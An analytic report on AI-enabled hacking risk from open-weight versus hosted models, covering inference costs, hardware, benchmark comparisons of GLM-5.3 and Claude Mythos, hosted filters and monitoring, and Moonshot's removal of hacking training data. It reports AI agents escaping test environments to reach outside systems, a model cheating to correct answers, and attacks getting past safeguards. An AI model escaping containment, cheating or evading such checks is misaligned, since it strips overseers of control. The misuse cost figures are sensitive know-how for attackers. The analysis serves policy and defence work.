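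Costs also fell unevenly across levels of ability, by 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, their costs will fall fastest soon after they first appear.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and accepts that the 2025 study was poor evidence for models that reason at length. Its own example uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow because very small models may never manage long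 tasks. It also warns that small distilled models do better on benchmarks than in practice.

If the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it falls by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 during the seven-month capability lag. So by the time an open-weight model catches up, the ability is likely to be cheaper as well as downloadable.

The newest series covers what customers pay. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. American businesses on its platform paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a fall of 41%. The series does not hold performance fixed, and prices fell partly because customers switched to cheaper models and partly because of price cuts, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The share of usage going to frontier models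 dropped from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Only 3.6% of the businesses used open-weight or Chinese models, so most of this competition was among closed models.

### The cost of finishing a task

UK AISI published costs for the hacking tests in which open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the short tasks, UK AISI compared models in pairs, using only the tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro.

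These figures use each model developer's advertised prices. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. Roytburg describes a price war among Chinese AI companies, so advertised prices may also be lower than a stable market would support.

Even $85 for 100 million tokens is only 85 cents per million, far below the usual price of output. This is probably because an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, processes the record of its work again at every step, and hosts charge little for text the model has just processed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists Moonshot AI's prices for the Kimi K3 model as $15 per million output tokens, $3 per million for new input and 30 cents per million for repeated input.

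The comparison of short tasks excludes every task that the cheaper model failed or solved only sometimes. A misuser cares about the cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. If a $1.19 run succeeded once in 50 attempts, a success would cost about $60, still less than one $85 run. But repetition helps only if the model can complete every step at least occasionally, and V4 Pro's weak result on the network leaves that in doubt. Failed attempts against a real target can also alert its defenders.

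Harder tasks need far more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell. In their example, the price of computing falls 10-fold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much of it, so the bill rises 10-fold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle when it ran its o3 model at high effort on an earlier version of the ARC benchmark.

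Open-weight models can also be expensive to run on hard tasks. Epoch AI spent roughly $1,000 on each working Firefox exploit it produced with GLM-5.3. Featherless, which hosts the model, charges $4.40 per million output tokens, so $1,000 would buy about 230 million tokens at that rate. A criminal group can easily afford $1,000 for one valuable target, but a thousand such exploits would cost about $1 million.

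### How much memory a model needs

For anyone who wants to run a model without a host, the main obstacle is memory. The size of the weights is

bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8.

A parameter is one of the model's weights. Developers often train with 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with most of its weights at 4 bits.

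Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits it needs 2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes, of memory. The published files are larger because Moonshot AI kept some parts of the model at higher precision. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured them at 1.56 terabytes. For GLM-5.3, the same calculation gives about 370 gigabytes, but an actual 4-bit version takes about 465 gigabytes, according to the guide from vLLM, free software for running models. A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

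| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits, by the formula | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, or two with eight H200s each |
| GLM-5.3 | about 743 billion | about 370 gigabytes | One server with eight H200s, even at 8 bits |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | reportedly 320 billion | about 160 gigabytes | Two H200s |

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and AI chips like it cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The entry for Flash is calculated from the chip's memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the two H200 servers among its tested configurations. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which suits a company with many customers better than a single user.

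All three are mixture-of-experts models or close relatives of one. Their networks contain many separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 main experts at a time, or 104 billion of its parameters. This greatly reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may use different experts.

Renting avoids the purchase price. Hyperstack runs Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. A lone user would waste most of that capacity. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens a second for each user on 16 newer chips, and 370 when a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. If a lone user of the $64 cluster got 118 tokens a second, a million output tokens would cost about $150, ten times Moonshot AI's price.

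Hosts can charge so much less because each pass through the weights serves many customers at once. Running the model privately to hide from a host is therefore expensive for a small misuser, but much cheaper per agent for a group that can keep many agents busy on the same machines. Even then, the company renting out the chips may know who the customer is, so customer checks at cloud companies may still help prevent misuse.

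### What fits on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of PhD-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The lag may be longer in practice because small models are more likely, in Epoch AI's view, to be tuned to benchmarks.

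That finding is over a year old, and it probably understates the lag for hacking. An RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with no room left for the text being processed. GLM-5.3 is almost 12 times too large. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a smaller model with the ability of GLM-5.2 would run on such a card by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 or February 2026. If Osman is right, this level of hacking skill would reach a gaming card about two years after closed models had it. This is one speaker's forecast, but it fits the suspicion that long, multi-step tasks need larger models.

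Desktop computers with unusually large memories can run some large models, though slowly. Alpha Insights describes a demonstration from January 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, ran on two linked Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. It generated 24 tokens a second. At that speed, the 5 million tokens that GPT-5.2 used on FrontierMath would take 58 hours, compared with less than four hours at the 370 tokens a second that vLLM reached with Kimi K3. The same two computers should also have enough memory for the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3. Someone willing to wait can therefore run a strong open-weight model without a host or cloud company, as long as they need only one or a few agents.

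Buying the equipment has become harder. Alderson reports that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. In spring 2026, The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that the rent for an H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen about 30% since November. The three big memory makers had already sold most of their 2026 supply. Gundlach and colleagues use a long-run fall in hardware costs averaged over years, but a buyer may face rising prices during a shortage.

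### Where computing power is still a constraint

Large campaigns need far more hardware than fits on a desk. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text all the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce running a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.6. The chips sit in racks of 72, and Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second. Its totals imply that one rack could serve about 3,600 agents that each read 25,000 tokens per request, but only about 300 that each read 128,000. Ten thousand agents would need about three racks in the first case and 34 racks, or about 2,400 chips, in the second. Real agents might need fewer chips, since the estimate ignores the computation saved when requests repeat earlier input.

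The same ten thousand agents could use a host instead. If each wrote 35 tokens a second, they would produce 1.26 billion tokens an hour. At the $4 per million that Moonshot AI charged for Kimi K2.6's output, they would cost about $5,000 an hour, or $120,000 a day, not counting input. The host would also probably notice a customer of that size.

Misusers compete with everyone else for this capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. It expected the price of large models' tokens to rise. The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the earlier estimate, and that demand for chips still exceeded supply. Yet Ramp's customers were paying less per token in September than in March. Some had moved to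 cheaper models, as Epoch AI had expected in a shortage, but developers had also cut their prices. So far, the chip shortage has not kept misusers from getting cheap tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to companies that could run open-weight models.

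What a misuser can do depends on the means available:

| Means | What they allow | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a host | Any hosted model, from a few cents or dollars per short task | The host can monitor and ban |
| One gaming card | Small models with older abilities | Memory, and weaker performance on long tasks |
| Two large-memory desktops | A few agents with a model the size of GLM-5.3 | Speed |
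| A rented cluster at $64 an hour | Private use of Kimi K3 | Cost, and any checks by the cloud company |
| Dozens of racks | Ten thousand agents on long tasks | Access to a data centre |

Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This is right about large-scale private use but less convincing for a single task, since a host that does not check its customers can supply the same model for a few dollars. Computing power limits how many targets an attacker can pursue, how many failed attempts they can make and how quickly they can work. Hosts and cloud companies therefore have some leverage over large campaigns, but very little over someone who needs one exploit or one set of instructions.

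The constraint also weakens each year. If costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold annually, a campaign that costs $120,000 a day now would cost $12,000 to $24,000 a day in a year with an equally capable model.

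## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: similar hacking skill, one hosted and one downloadable

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general sale and gave it only to selected defenders. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic can still filter, monitor and cut off everyone who uses its model, while Z.ai can do so only for customers of its own service. Comparing the two releases therefore gives fairly direct evidence of how much hosting a model helps prevent misuse, and for how long.

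### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations the model for defensive work. The members include rival AI developers. The programme aims to find and repair flaws in the software behind banks, hospitals, energy and transport before attackers have models as good, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

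Anthropic's biggest worry in its internal tests was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and combine those into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Earlier models rarely got that far. When Anthropic had its models attack flaws in Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum.

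Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many early hacking benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Harder tests that appeared later, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed that Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, the model finished the simulated company network in six of ten attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

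*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic's own staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that Glasswing's members used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Maintainers still have to fix each flaw, and users have to install the fix. Chmura expected more attacks in the months after April on known, unpatched flaws in widely used software.

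Restricted access also leaves some defenders out. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, objects that open-source maintainers outside such a programme will miss bugs they could otherwise find. Meanwhile, attackers with enough motivation will get hold of a frontier model, or train an open-weight model further until it is good enough.

### How GLM-5.3 came out

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Z.ai also offered to audit open-source projects and published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 of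 them, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The German site KIberblick (2026) dates the release of the weights to 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Z.ai wrote in its model card for GLM-5.3 that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the post-training of GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes the training method. Z.ai wanted more training environments than its staff could build by hand, so AI agents built many of them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Some tasks deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but its ability to exploit flaws grew much more than Z.ai intended.

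This route to the skill makes any attempt to withhold it less effective. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and antirez raises the possibility that a well-funded organisation with suitable training tasks could have trained the model further itself. That would have required many chips and a good deal of expertise, so Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 helped ordinary criminals more than it helped states.

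Z.ai described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. But it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

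### How good GLM-5.3 is

Z.ai compared its model with Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview:

| Z.ai's test results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

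The first row attracted headlines because an open-weight model came out ahead, but the leading models all score within a point and a half of one another. Mythos Preview had already scored 83.1% on CyberGym in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% in Z.ai's comparison. A high score also doesn't mean a model has made many real discoveries. To earn credit, a model has to make the program fail in a way that confirms the flaw. The Italian technology firm noze notes that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, 759 crashes yielded only 9 that people confirmed after checking. The models differ much more in the exploitation rows, where GLM-5.3 reached about 50 to 70% of Mythos 5's results.

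CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It put the model about four months behind the best American models, a shorter lag than Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 earned 61.1% of the credit on ExploitBench, while the best American model earned 100%. On ExploitGym, the figures were 9.4% and 44.4%.

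Anthropic's analysis followed on 29 September and made the gap look much smaller. Fasano and colleagues ran the 41 ExploitBench tasks ten times each and counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, with 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. The six-success difference on ExploitBench is well within chance, and the results fit either equal skill or a modest advantage for Mythos Preview.

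CAISI's and Anthropic's findings do not contradict each other. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with its April model, Mythos Preview, instead of the strongest model available in September. GLM-5.3 could have roughly caught up with Mythos Preview and still been well behind the frontier, which had advanced since April.

In the first ExploitBench run by Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 of 16 points, below GLM-5.2's 2.80, because on 32 of the 41 tasks it never submitted its work to the scoring program. Japan AISI then corrected three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, and GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), also reports that GLM-5.3 reached the highest stage of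 exploitation for eight flaws, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The comparison with Opus is less certain because Japan AISI did not repeat that test with the corrected settings.

| Tester | What counted on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial credit | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
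| Japan AISI | Partial credit, one attempt | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, ten attempts per task | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |

A tester who had stopped after the first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor, which could mislead anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe to publish. Japan AISI warns against treating a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability, because attackers can change the set-up of a downloaded model as often as they like.

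All 41 tasks together cost Japan AISI an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution for seven flaws, at about $97 per success including the cost of failures. These exploits attacked V8 alone and would not get past a real browser's other barriers, including the sandbox that confines whatever runs inside it. The flaws were also public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them or even finished exploits.

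Two trials at Anthropic came closer to real conditions. In one, GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, and a researcher spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other trial, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a working attack from a known flaw in Chrome in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, that run would have cost about $20. An expert ran each trial, and two successes are too few to show how often such a session fails.

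An attacker also has to move through a network once inside. The security company Irregular tested this with 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It moved between machines and wrote and repaired its own tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different set of simulated attacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

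Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. A model can spot a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the memorized original, but that would not reveal a flaw already in the original. The test therefore probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws that nobody has noticed. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code in the same way.

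### Who gains from the warnings

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that readers who take the analysis as proof that closed models are better are relying on a company that profits from that conclusion. OpenAI has a similar interest. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably make the threat grow much faster. On the other side, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) names Jensen Huang as the leading advocate of more open American models, and his company, Nvidia, makes the kind of chips needed to run them.

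The central finding has support from outside Anthropic. CAISI and Japan AISI, neither of which sells models, also found that GLM-5.3 can build exploits, and Z.ai itself published high scores for the model. Anthropic's interest shows more in its framing. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's April model makes the gap look as small as possible, and Anthropic describes the release as lacking meaningful safeguards without mentioning the two weeks Z.ai spent on them. As released, GLM-5.3 refuses more than 90% of openly harmful requests, but it refused none of Irregular's 13 attacks.

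### What a host can do

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for help with a break-in. The host can act at six points:

1. A filter reads the request and can block it before the model starts.
2. A second filter reads the answer and can stop it partway.
3. The host keeps a record, so that software or an analyst can later look for a pattern across hundreds of requests that seem harmless one at a time.
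4. If the pattern looks criminal, the host closes the account and may report the customer.
5. It can use what it has learned to correct the model or its filters for every customer at once.
6. If a correction is not enough, it can restrict the model to customers it has vetted, or withdraw it.

An organisation that runs downloaded weights itself is responsible for access controls, records and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A hospital or bank may handle these well, but a criminal has no reason to put them in place.

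Any company can host GLM-5.3, and one host without filters would serve the customers that the others turned away. Misuse of Claude is easier to prevent because Anthropic decides who may sell access to it.

### Evidence that hosted safeguards work

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence, though it concerns questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters placed around a Claude model, one for requests and one for answers. Both filters were smaller models trained on examples that another model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so Anthropic could change the list and retrain them quickly. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary customers' requests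 and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration for a week in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels. Even a strong filter can evidently fail against a few determined people, and the host then has to rely on its records and its power to close accounts.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced the computing power needed by having a lightweight check read all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Anthropic reports that this takes about one-fortieth of the computing power of running the stronger check on everything, and that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Expense is therefore no longer a good reason for a large host to go without filters.

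Even if a filter rarely raises false alarms, people still have to review what it flags. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious and the filter catches every one. If it also wrongly stops 0.05% of legitimate requests, it will stop about five of them for each malicious one. A host that closed accounts after a single alarm would mostly punish innocent customers, so it has to look at a customer's wider behaviour first.

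Hacking is harder to filter than weapons. Very few people have a legitimate need for a nerve gas recipe, but security staff ask for exploits every day because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious. Their requests can look exactly like an attacker's, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders. Hugging Face found this when American models would not help it investigate a break-in.

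Fasano and colleagues compared how well the two developers' safeguards prevent misuse for hacking. In their simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic designed the attacks and built one of the two sets of safeguards, so an outside test would carry more weight. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect, given that Anthropic hosts Claude and GLM-5.3 can be downloaded.

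Records give a host a second chance to find what its filters missed. After some of its models had reached outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of such tests and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August it found records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Even with complete records and every reason to look, Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in, and without records nobody could have found it from the developer's side. The records came from Anthropic's own tests, but the same reasoning applies to customers' conversations.

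### One model under two names

Anthropic accommodates defenders by selling one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against hacking and is on general sale. Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its models that are best at exploiting flaws. Both companies check who is asking because a host can hardly tell whether a given request is malicious, and identity is easier to establish.

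CAISI and Anthropic both ran the American models with their safeguards off, as in the earlier tests of Kimi K3. But an ordinary misuser has to choose between GLM-5.3 as downloaded and Fable 5 with its filters on.

Vetting burdens small defenders. A large bank can complete an application and sign a contract more easily than a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings, although the bank may depend on that library. Z.ai used this argument for GLM-5.3, saying that advanced tools should not belong to a few closed providers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 supports the argument. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change also gives a political reason for open models, which is to prevent a small group from holding too much power over the technology.

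Z.ai cannot copy the division into Fable and Mythos for people who download its model, because everyone gets the same file.

### What criminals actually use

There is little evidence about which models criminals use, and what exists is skewed toward closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI can report misuse of their own models because they see the accounts, but developers cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Victims can study the tools an intruder left behind, but those tools seldom reveal which model wrote them.

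Those reports show that hosted safeguards sometimes fail. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes two cases that Anthropic documented, one of criminal hacking and one of espionage, in which attackers used Claude for several stages of a break-in. In both cases, Claude was a closed model with filters and monitoring.

For open models there are a few individual cases. According to Axios, the security company Dream found in August that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't establish that the attackers used an open model, because an agent is the software that directs a model, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. Japan AISI's report of 30 October is more specific, mentioning reports of attackers who took over somebody else's cloud account and ran an open-weight model there. The victim then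 pays for the expensive hardware, and the attackers avoid the cloud company's customer checks because it has already checked the account's owner.

People who make sexual images of children favour open models because they work offline and nobody moderates them, according to Internet Watch Foundation findings cited in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Hackers have the same reason to want privacy, but fewer of them can run GLM-5.3 privately, because it needs data-centre hardware or a pair of unusually large desktops, whereas image generators run on an ordinary computer.

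Saxe argues that criminals have more to gain from a private model of moderate skill than from Mythos. Most criminal groups already buy stolen passwords and ready-made tools, so they don't need a brilliant exploit. They break in, stay in, and spread across the victim's network through many ordinary steps. An agent that handles all of those steps without a host monitoring it would let a few people run many break-ins at once. If Saxe is right, GLM-5.2 crossed the important threshold for ordinary crime in June, and the months that Glasswing gained on exploits did little to prevent such crime. This expert forecast fits how criminal groups work, but there are too few known cases to confirm it.

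The most important missing figure is the share of banned customers who move to an open-weight model. It is the last factor in the formula for safety leverage, and without it nobody can say how much harm a ban at Anthropic prevents. A closed developer doesn't learn whether a customer who leaves has given up or switched to another model. Police could help fill this gap by recording which models they find on seized computers.

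### Does the first developer keep most of the leverage?

Some people accept that skills spread but still think the leading closed developers matter most, because they encounter every new danger first. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and expects that lead to last. If the leaders learn to control their own models, but an open-weight model of the same strength would be dangerous, they have six months to warn everyone and prepare. He expects defenders to have the advantage even after that, so he sees no need to ban open weights now.

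The events of 2026 support the first part. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test based on ExploitGym, and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed also began in its own tests. Only the developer, not a host, regulator or maintainer, could have prevented the escapes, by building a better test environment. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control by itself.

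Similar reasoning applies to self-improvement, where AI does much of the work of building better AI. The developers with the best models and the most chips can use them to build the next model, so they would probably reach this stage first and would decide how fast to proceed and what to check along the way. If self-improvement sped up their work, their lead over open-weight developers could grow, leaving more time to prepare. The lead could also shrink, since followers could use the previous generation of models to speed up their own research.

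Being first gives a developer the opportunity to prevent such harm, but not the ability to do so. Alexander himself writes that nobody yet knows how to align AI, or make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. A company that cannot explain why its own agent left a test has little leverage over the danger, even though nobody else has more.

The argument is much weaker for misuse, because people who intend harm can wait for open models to catch up. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on the risks of open models, argues in reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the safeguards built into closed models offer little or no protection once others publish models of similar strength. Many developers of open-weight models include few safeguards, and users can remove those. A column in Lawfare goes further and tells governments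 to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a home computer. Its author calls the effort to keep such models from bad actors unwinnable, and wants governments to put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of companies.

"Unwinnable" is too strong for the short term. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, and few desktop computers can run even GLM-5.3. For now, the restriction on Mythos 5 keeps its extra skill from anyone who cannot pass Anthropic's vetting or find an equivalent elsewhere. But the restriction withholds only the newest abilities, and which abilities those are keeps changing. By the end of August, Anthropic could no longer keep the abilities of its April model from a capable attacker, however good its filters were.

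Anthropic, the first developer, gave the defenders it chose a 143-day head start with Mythos Preview. If defenders finish repairs at a constant average rate, as Commey assumes, a team that needs three months on average has a 79% chance of finishing in that time, and a team that needs two years on average has an 18% chance. Whether the head start was long enough depended mostly on how fast those teams could repair their software.

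## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing dangerous skills before the weights are published

Z.ai's only safeguard in the weights of GLM-5.3 was refusal training, and attackers usually got past it in Anthropic's tests. Two months later, its competitor Moonshot AI tried a safeguard that might last longer. It removed hacking material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026, so that the model would learn less about how to hack. A developer loses its filters, records and account bans when it publishes weights, so leaving dangerous skills out of the model may be its last chance to prevent misuse.

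### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot's Kimi blog. Moonshot ran reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks at once, and the resulting model is close to the best closed models at coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The model's hacking ability rose along with its other abilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security-related text in mid-training, a stage between the first large training run and post-training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier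 of cyber capability". The announcement came a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

Moonshot also trained a version without the removals, so the two can be compared. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

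| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 by 9.5 points, from 57.2 to 47.7, so about five-sixths of the improvement survived. An attacker might recover some of the lost points by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would succeed about 43% of the time, and a fourth attempt would raise its score to 89%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than that, but anyone with a private copy can make as many as they can afford.

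The benefit also depends on what else people can download. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the released K3.1 Pro. Without the removals, the best score available to someone able to run either model would have been 90.5%. The removals therefore lowered the best available score by about 5 points, half the difference between the two Kimi versions' scores.

Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it. It is probably easier than ExploitBench. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but completed none of the 41 exploits when UK AISI / CAISI tested it on ExploitBench in July. A score of 81% on Moonshot's test therefore does not mean K3.1 Pro could break most browsers. Moonshot also says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but outsiders cannot check this on an in-house test.

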